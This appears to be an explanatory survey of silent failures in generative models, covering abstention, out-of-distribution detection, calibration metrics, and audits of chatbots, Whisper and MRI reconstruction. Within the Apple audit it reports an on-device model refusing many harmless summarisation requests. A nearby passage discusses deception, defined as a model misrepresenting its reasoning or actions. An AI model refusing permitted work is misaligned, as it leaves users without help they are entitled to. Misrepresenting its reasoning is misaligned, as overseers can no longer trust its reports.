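# Silent failures in generative models: fluent wrong answers, abstention and out-of-distribution detection

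## Classifiers, generators and unfamiliar inputs

A generative model, or generator, is a machine-learning model that outputs a sequence or an image, usually by sampling it piece by piece. Examples include chatbots, translation systems, speech transcribers and image generators. When an input is unlike the training data, or requires a fact that barely appears in the data, a generator often returns an answer anyway, and the answer can be fluent, specific and wrong. Such an output is a silent failure because it looks like a normal answer and gives its recipient no usable sign of the error. In text models, a plausible falsehood is commonly called a hallucination. Most of the tools for studying the problem come from older work on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

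In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of an obscure person, Kalai himself, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model could have abstained, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Instead, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the same format as a correct answer.

### Training distributions and shift

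The training distribution is the process behind the training data, treated as a probability distribution over possible examples. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, it is roughly what the BBC tends to publish. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines distribution shift as a change in the data between training and deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast have changed, but the streets contain the same kinds of object, so the model's list of labels still includes the correct ones. Researchers call this covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces classes that the training data never contained. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues,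 2025), a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane, for which it has no correct label.

Shifts also vary in size. For the BBC summariser, an article from CNN is a near shift because it comes from another publisher but is still news. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) classed test data from other news outlets as near, and chat dialogues and forum posts as far. A cooking recipe, which Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) use as an example for a news summariser in *AP-OOD*, would also count as far.

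Hofmann and colleagues define an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one whose probability density under the training distribution falls below some threshold ε. Nobody knows the true density of news articles or photographs, so every practical detector substitutes its own score, and somebody has to pick the threshold. The terms "near" and "far" are defined even less precisely. One test in the image benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as its in-distribution data. The near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied categories, sorting by meaning became ambiguous, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near inputs are therefore harder to detect there partly by construction.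 *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes near from far covariate shift more by difficulty than by measured distance. For a model trained on much of the web, even the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is disputed.

### From an input to an answer

A classifier's last layer computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

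p(label k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a classifier gives cat, dog and rabbit logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities of the listed labels always add up to 1, so when the input is an airplane, the classifier still divides all the probability among cat, dog and rabbit, unless its designers have added a label for everything else.

A language model repeats this operation many times. Its "labels" are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is the product of the steps:

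p(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | y_before, x)

where y_before stands for the tokens already written. Each choice becomes part of the input to the next. Ren and colleagues draw two consequences for unfamiliar inputs: errors propagate and grow along the sequence, and the space of possible bad outputs is far larger than a list of labels, since the model can write any text at all.

In the birthday example, a model with no information about the date might write a day, a hyphen and a month, each as one token. If it spreads its probability evenly over the possible days and months, the day gets about 1/30, the hyphen close to 1, and the month 1/12, so the full answer has a probability of about 1/360. Such products shrink as answers get longer, which makes it hard to compare short answers with long ones. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token,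 which equals the T-th root of 1/p(y | x) for an answer of T tokens. Here it is the cube root of 360, about 7.1, roughly the same as for seven equally likely options at every token.

Because of this averaging, the perplexity of the whole answer drops to about 2.7 if the model first writes three entirely predictable words, such as "It falls on", even though the date is still a blind guess.

### The option to reject

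The idea that a machine should sometimes give no answer is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters degraded by wear and noise. His design had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and he looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

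Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering carries an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer above 0.8 and reject below it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, as long as one knows that it is above 0.8.

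Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs for which the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, such as a smudged character that could be an O or a Q. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to the training examples, such as a Chinese character given to a model trained on Latin letters. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, also include rare inputs and inputs from a shifted distribution under novelty. The obscure birthday is a case of rarity, because the question is in ordinary English and only the fact is rare.

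A novelty check often works as a filter in front of the model, testing the input without using the model's answer. Engineers can add such a filter to any system. However, Hendrickx and colleagues note that the filter shares no information with the model, so it cannot always exploit the model's own pattern of mistakes.

Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers. If it answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on answered questions, the selective risk, is 5%. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took a trained deep image classifier, used its highest softmax probability as the confidence score, and searched on labelled examples for a threshold that would keep the selective risk under a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. On CIFAR-10, the network was about 93.5% accurate when it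 answered everything. With a limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. Raising the limit to 5% increased coverage to 96%. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it does not apply under the shifts described above.

### The maximum-probability detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked how well a classifier's highest label probability works as a detector. Their method flags an input if that probability falls below a threshold. They tested it on two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first was to detect inputs that the classifier would get wrong, and the second was to detect inputs from a different source than the training data. They also coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", according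 to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

A detector's hit rate depends on the threshold for flagging an input. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive case (here, an unfamiliar input) gets a higher score than a random negative case. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair an unfamiliar input with a familiar one, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100.

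Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked better than the classifiers' high probabilities on noise and mistakes would suggest. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, but real digits tended to score even higher, and the detector separated the two with an AUROC of 90 out of 100. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's top probability averaged 80% on its mistakes, yet the detector separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 93.

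Newer methods have not made the baseline maximum-probability detector obsolete. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none consistently performed best. The baseline scored 88.0 on near inputs and 90.7 on far inputs with CIFAR-10, and 76.0 and 85.2 with ImageNet.

A detector with an AUROC in the eighties can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at any threshold a working system could use, so papers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, written FPR95 or FPR@95. If the threshold is set to accept 950 of 1,000 familiar inputs, and 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones also get through, FPR95 is 60%. Hofmann and colleagues report that a detector for the BBC summariser had an AUROC of 86 on articles from other news publishers but an FPR95 of 64%, meaning that it let through nearly two thirds of those articles.

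Papers differ in which class they call "positive". Li and colleagues use the version just given, as do Hofmann and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Swapping the classes can change a detector's FPR95 but doesn't change its AUROC.

Across 14 image models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the maximum-probability detector and closely related detectors had an average FPR95 above 60%. They argue that this happens because a low top probability reflects doubt about which label fits, and an ordinary photograph can raise that doubt, for example by showing objects from several known classes. When they compared such photographs with images of unseen classes, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. An unfamiliar image can also get a confident label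 if it shares the features that separate one known class from another.

### Calibration and discrimination

The 91% on random noise is a failure of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Their summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

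ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Larger networks are not always more overconfident, however. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs, including Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. Guo and colleagues also showed that a correction with one adjustable parameter, fitted on held-out data, removed most of the miscalibration on most of their datasets. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution, so a good ECE on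 familiar inputs is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

A perfectly calibrated model's confidence scores may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation, called discrimination, with right answers as the positive cases and confidence as the score. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5. No confidence threshold helps, because the system answers everything and errs 30% of the time if the threshold is below 70%, and answers nothing if it is above 70%.

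A second model, also right 70% of the time, might assign 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones. It would be badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.29, but its AUROC would be 1.0, and a confidence threshold of 98.5% would remove every error at 70% coverage.

An extreme version of the first model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 as the birthday of any person. It will be right about once in 365 tries, as its probabilities imply, without knowing anyone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about language, noting that a uniform distribution over all strings passes their calibration measure with no knowledge of the language. To follow the instruction "answer only if you know", a model needs scores that are higher for the people whose birthdays it can supply correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs only this ranking, because it finds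 the threshold by checking labelled examples. Chow's rule sets the threshold in advance from the penalty for an error, so it also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate, at least near the threshold.

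## What makes a failure silent

A failure is silent when the output is wrong, it has the form of a normal answer, and the recipient has no signal that it is wrong. The birthdays that a model invented for Kalai meet all three conditions.

What counts as wrong depends on the task. A trivia answer has to match the facts, and a transcript has to match the recording. A false-premise question presupposes something untrue, such as the existence of an invented person. Any substantive answer to it is wrong, because the right response is to abstain or to point out the false premise.

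The third condition depends on the recipient. A stranger who sees one date in the usual format has no reason to doubt it, but one who asks three times and gets three different dates can tell that at least two are wrong. Kalai knows his own birthday, so he would recognize a wrong date the first time he asked. The same output can therefore be a silent failure for one person and an obvious mistake for another, depending on what they know and which checks they can make.

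A signal also has to separate wrong answers from right ones. A notice under every chatbot reply that the model can make mistakes doesn't do this, because it appears under right and wrong replies alike. The recipient needs a score with an AUROC well above 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC is computed over many outputs, so a single answer can't show that a model tends to fail silently. Showing that requires a collection of right and wrong outputs and a list of the signals a recipient could use.

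### Neighbouring failures

A refusal may be a mistake, as when a model declines to summarise a harmless email, but the recipient can see that there is no answer. Visible nonsense fails the second condition. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a transcript that has "orchestra violence" where the speaker meant violins, which a reader can easily correct. Speech transcribers can also get stuck in a loop. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that a single audio clip could produce hundreds of copies of one token.

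A hedged error, such as "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure", comes with a warning. The warning helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

Hallucinations and silent failures overlap but are not the same. If a model invents a web address and the user clicks on it, the hallucination is no longer silent. If a transcription model drops a sentence from the middle of an interview and the transcript still reads normally, the omission is a silent failure even though the model invented nothing.

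OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a user-facing response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A confident answer would qualify if the model's reasoning text was full of doubt. A silent failure doesn't require such a mismatch, since a model can produce a false birthday with no trace of doubt anywhere. Readers can't tell the two apart from the answer alone, and an investigator needs the reasoning text or other evidence about the model's internals. OpenAI classifies confident answers about missing images as deception, although such an answer alone doesn't show whether the model registered that the image was missing.

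### An audit of Apple's on-device model

In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested the third condition directly in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*. They asked whether a user or a small developer could notice the errors of Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and typically runs without a fallback model or moderation on a server. They queried it on a laptop through Apple's public interface for app developers. Apple's own published results are for a specialised configuration that outside developers cannot use.

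Each answer had to include the model's confidence out of 100, and the audit counted 80 or more as confident. An automatic grader scored the Apple model and three open models of similar size on the same questions. The results below are percentages, except in the last row.

| Measure | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers to false-premise questions | 69.1 | 26.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
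| Refusals of harmless summaries | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Confident wrong answers to factual questions | 67.9 | 66.0 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The Apple model abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions and 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions. Most of its refusals were of legitimate requests. It refused to summarise 57 of 310 ordinary texts, such as emails and news items, and Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for 1 text out of 304. When the model did summarise, it stayed closer to the source than the other three models did. Pandey and colleagues argue that no single threshold could fix both problems, since a more permissive one would increase confabulation and a stricter one would increase refusals.

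On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was just under 30%. Its expected calibration error of 70 percentage points almost entirely reflects that gap, because its confidence was almost constant. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, is more informative. It was close to 0.5 for all four models, which is no better than chance.

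The next test was for what the audit calls surface indistinguishability. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 short, confident answers from the Apple model, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could read off a single output, including length, readability, hedging words, specificity and stated confidence. To compare right and wrong answers on each feature, they used Cliff's delta:

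δ = P(right answer scores higher) − P(wrong answer scores higher)

AUROC equals (1 + δ) / 2 if ties count as half. The largest absolute δ for any feature was 0.052, so the best single feature had an AUROC of about 0.53. Two classifiers that combined all 15 features reached 0.548 and 0.566.

Pandey and colleagues describe this as statistically equivalent to chance, by which they mean that the AUROC was reliably below 0.60, the minimum they chose for a useful filter. The 95% confidence intervals lay entirely above 0.5, so the surface features carried a little information, but not enough to act on. The audit also states that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than those of any other model tested, but the AUROC it reports for Gemma, 0.542, is slightly lower than the Apple model's.

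The 15 features leave out what an answer means. Someone who knows a little about the subject may find a date or a name implausible however it is phrased. The audit also had no human participants, so it describes a recipient who has one output and no relevant knowledge. People asking questions are often in that position, but how often they are misled has not been measured.

A recipient who can make more queries can catch more wrong answers. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and had the system abstain when the answers disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident confabulations fell from 57 (75.0%) to 2 (2.6%). On 103 factual questions, the accuracy of the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but coverage fell to 28.2%. The abstention rule removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers and withheld 20 of the 44 correct ones. It also required five times as much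 generation, which takes more time and battery power on a phone.

The rates come from one small model on short answers, and Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of it they tested. The results for Llama and Ministral show that 69% is not typical even of small models, though those models ran on a hosted service rather than on a device. Automatic grading may also have affected the rates. The grader required an exact match after standardising the text, so it could mark a right answer wrong if the wording was unexpected. It detected abstentions from a list of phrases, so it could miss a premise corrected in an unusual way. Pandey and colleagues also tested five-sample agreement at only one tuned setting.

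### Images that were never there

When a model describes a missing image, the reader may not know it isn't there, even though software can check whether a file is attached.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with the images removed. Its older reasoning model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. During training, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task.

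In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates on a broader test. They wrote questions about images in 20 categories, supplied no images, and counted the answers that described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning the missing image. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested, most of them from 2025, did this over 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in model evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

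The two results for GPT-5 are not directly comparable, because the questions, prompts and settings differed. OpenAI's training examples also closely resembled its own test. The low rate on charts is therefore weak evidence of how the model responds when a skin photograph is missing.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without providing the images, repeating each request 200 times. Many answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload and no error message appears, a reply that describes a melanoma is a silent failure for the patient. The app could prevent this by checking for the file.

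That check doesn't help when an image is present but the model ignores it. *Mirage* reports that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images, because the answers to many questions can be inferred from their text. Under the definition used here, a right answer obtained this way is not a silent failure, but the accompanying description of the image is one if someone relies on it. Good scores can hide the model's habit of ignoring images until the text of a question points to the wrong answer.

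*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that this behaviour can't be observed from the output alone when an image is attached, and compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. Wrong images are harder for a model to reject than blank ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that eliminated answers to blank images. The remaining failures were answers to genuine images of the right kind that belonged to a different question, and the trained model also declined some valid images.

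### Speech over silence

Checking a transcript requires listening to the recording. Koenecke and colleagues did this for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech transcriber. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short interview segments through it, from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and from a control group. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. It added that a boy had "killed a number of people" to a segment about the boy taking an umbrella, and "That's my daughter" to one about a father rescuing a cat.

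*Calm-Whisper* (2025) claims that reviewers can recognise and filter most hallucinations that occur during speech. That is plausible for the umbrella story, which soon becomes incoherent. But a reviewer without the recording would have no reason to remove the mention of the daughter.

Word error rate, the standard accuracy measure, doesn't reveal the problem either. It adds up the substituted, inserted and deleted words and divides by the number of words spoken, so a harmless slip and an invented fact can count equally. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, by Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), Whisper had the third-best word error rate of six commercial services for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia. It was also the only service in which the researchers found hallucinations. They confirmed 56, of which 53 affected speakers with aphasia. Long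 pauses made hallucinations more likely, which helps explain the imbalance.

Mei and colleagues collected those transcripts in October 2023, and the problem has since appeared in other systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer speech recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of a set of noise recordings, for which the correct transcript is empty.

How often Whisper itself produces text for non-speech audio depends on the audio and on what counts as output. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 97.0% of 600 music clips. Both figures are 100% if a lone full stop counts as output. An earlier study by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs.

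Repeated runs can expose some of these inventions. Koenecke and colleagues found their cases by transcribing everything twice and reviewing by hand the passages that changed. They note that this undercounts hallucinations, because it misses any that are the same both times. Zolkepli's results suggest that this matters, since Whisper tends to hallucinate the same few stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching".

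Other checks require the audio or the model, so a person who receives only the text cannot use them. Speech-detection software can flag words transcribed from a stretch of audio with no voice. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) showed that Whisper's internal activations contain information that distinguishes hallucinated output from real transcription.

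Sometimes a transcript can't be checked because the audio no longer exists. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes a medical transcription tool that Nabla built on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians were using the tool, and it erased the original recordings, which the company said was for data safety. Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve the notes quickly. A clinician who was in the room may remember what the patient said, but a colleague who reads the notes a year later can't check them. Deaf people who rely on automatic captions have a similar problem even while the audio is playing.

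Evaluators in Ontario could check the notes written by AI scribes, which write up conversations between doctors and patients, because they used simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the evaluators found incorrect, invented or missing information in notes from most of the approved systems. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), 9 of the 20 systems fabricated information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

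Making a transcriber less likely to invent words can make it more likely to miss speech, which is also a silent failure. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that its developers had also trained on non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which somebody repeated a word or phrase. An empty transcript is correct when nobody speaks, so the reader cannot tell from it whether the system missed speech.

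### Plausible anatomy

In medical image reconstruction, even someone with all the recorded data may be unable to find an error. Taking fewer measurements makes a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan faster, but software then has to reconstruct the full image from incomplete data.

Write x for the true image, f for the measuring process and φ for the reconstruction software. Suppose that adding a small detail d to the image leaves the measurements unchanged:

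f(x + d) = f(x)

The software receives the same input whether or not the patient has the detail, so a deterministic program must return the same image, φ(f(x)), in both cases. That image is therefore wrong in one of them. Comparing the reconstruction with the measurements cannot reveal the error, because images with and without the detail both fit the measurements.

Real measurements are noisy, so two different images can be confused even when their measurements are only nearly equal. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes an experiment that pasted details from one brain scan into another and selected combinations that barely changed the measurements. Several of the altered images looked realistic. The reconstructions generally resembled the original scan without the added detail, so if a patient really had that detail, the reconstruction would have omitted it.

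Software can also add structures. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that methods trained on many people can introduce features that are common among the training subjects but absent from the patient, and that these can closely resemble real anatomy. This becomes a problem of distribution shift when the patient belongs to a population that the training data didn't cover. In a case study in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), a neural network trained on adults' scans produced false structures when researchers applied it to children's scans. The researchers tuned their detector so that the areas it flagged overlapped with false structures found by a separate mathematical analysis. That analysis needs an exact description of the measuring process, which a radiologist looking at the finished image does not have.

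The problem also occurs outside medicine. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, found visually plausible artefacts in reconstructed astronomical images, which they could identify because they had the true images for comparison. A hospital would need a second, fully sampled scan to make that comparison, which would take the time that the faster method was supposed to save.

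## Why a classifier's doubt shows and a generator's does not

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector works because a classifier's top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. A language model also computes probabilities, but its wrong answers to obscure questions look like its right ones. Both kinds of model fall back on a default when the input gives them little useful information, but a classifier's output shows the user more of the resulting doubt.

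### The best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one fixed output. That output is close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

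Here y_i are the N training labels, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise. The input does not appear in the formula.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. If a classifier must make the same prediction for every input, this loss is lowest when the probability of each label equals its share of the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 training pictures show cats and 40 show dogs. A network that gives "cat" the probability q for every picture has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q = 0.6, compared with 0.98 when q = 0.9. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 10% for each, so a classifier that drifts towards that prediction becomes visibly less confident.

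Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ(x) by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias, giving Wφ(x) + b. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few combinations of features found in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside those combinations, so Wφ(x) is smaller, and the signal weakens further from layer to layer. The biases are the same for every input, so they come to dominate the output.

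Kang and colleagues checked these steps on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the features shrank in the later layers and overlapped less with the weights. They also calculated what the network would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result closely matched the best constant. The reason the biases have this property is less clear. In a simplified network they analysed mathematically, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to being misclassified. It matches the best constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the rest.

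The broader evidence comes from eight datasets, with shifts such as photographs to sketches, sharp faces to blurred ones, and skin lesions from patients in different countries. Kang and colleagues measured each shift by training a small model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the best constant prediction. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks that predict a number with a margin of uncertainty gave wider margins as the shift grew, so outputs shrinking to zero can't fully explain the pattern.

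These are averages over whole datasets, so they are of little use for judging any single input. The evidence from text is also weak. It comes from one set of Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only those the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes anyway, so this selection could explain some of the trend.

Drifting towards the best constant makes a network abstain only if abstaining is the best constant choice. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task that scored a right label +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. The reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images got noisier.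 An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its default is a spread over labels and it still had to pick one, so its doubt showed only in its probabilities.

### What a language model falls back on

Developers first train a language model on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of requests and suitable responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar default in models after fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning examples require facts that the model did not pick up in the first stage. It has little to connect such a question with its answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with questions like that. The study calls this an intelligent "blind guess":

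P_unf = argmin_P Σ_{i in D_unf} L(P, s_i)

The sum runs only over D_unf, the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and s_i is the target response or reward for example i. Unlike an ordinary network's default, which reflects all of its training labels, this default reflects the examples the model was least able to learn.

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three ways of labelling the fine-tuning data:

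- With the true answer on every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions and true answers on the rest, it said "I don't know" more and more often.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels but no link to familiarity, it gave a mixture of answers and abstentions that did not vary with familiarity.

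The last result shows that the added examples of abstention have to be attached to questions the model cannot answer. A multiple-choice test made the default easier to see. When the correct answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions also approached 50% for each.

The study then replaced the labels with rewards for the model's own responses, +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, which is −1.75 for a blind guess among four options. When abstaining also scored −3, it was never better than answering, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher expected reward only if p was above 0.6, and the model learned to abstain on those questions. Benchmarks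 that give no credit for abstaining create a similar incentive to guess, which later training methods are designed to reverse.

Checking every fact in biographies and plot summaries during training is slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the rewards. This reward model also fell back on default predictions for unfamiliar material, and those defaults depended on its training texts. When the texts came from GPT-3.5, it overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar material. When they came from Llama 2 itself, which usually got unfamiliar facts wrong, it learned to predict low rewards. Training with the Llama 2-based reward model raised the share of true facts in plot summaries to 80%, compared with 54% for the other reward model and 45% for ordinary fine-tuning. As subjects became more obscure, the ordinarily fine-tuned model kept writing about the same amount of detail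 but got more of it wrong.

All these results come from one small model, fine-tuned for narrow tasks and tested on questions from the same source as its fine-tuning data. They also don't show what happens with the many questions that are partly familiar.

Without such fine-tuning, small models trained to predict text did not learn to put their doubt into words. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model trained only on Classical Chinese. Invented historical events were harder for it to predict than real ones, with 2.39 times the perplexity. But phrases such as "not known" appeared in only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to a convention in the training texts, where a minister professes ignorance before giving a detailed answer. The difference between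 the two rates is only suggestive, since it comes from successive versions of a single model. Seven other small models, in English and Japanese, also did not express doubt when they should have.

### One draw from many possible answers

Suppose a classifier has 365 labels, one for each possible birthday, and no information about the person. It gives every date a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%, and anyone who sees that number can tell that the top label is arbitrary. A generator with the same probabilities samples one date and writes it down. The reader would see the same text if the generator had given that date a probability of 99%.

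*SAGE* (2026) gives the example of two models, one that spreads its probability evenly over answers A, B, C and D and one that puts 97% on A. If both answer A, nothing in that answer distinguishes them. *SAGE* concludes that training on single responses can't teach a model how much uncertainty to express, because the data don't include the other answers it might have given.

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, when asked, could summarise the range of answers they would give to a question. Even advanced reasoning models struggled. Sampling many answers and then summarising them worked much better.

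Repeated sampling would usually reveal that the birthday was a blind guess. Three random draws from 365 dates are all different more than 99% of the time, which fits the three different dates that Kalai received. But many systems can run without randomness, always choosing the most probable token. They then give the same date every time, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

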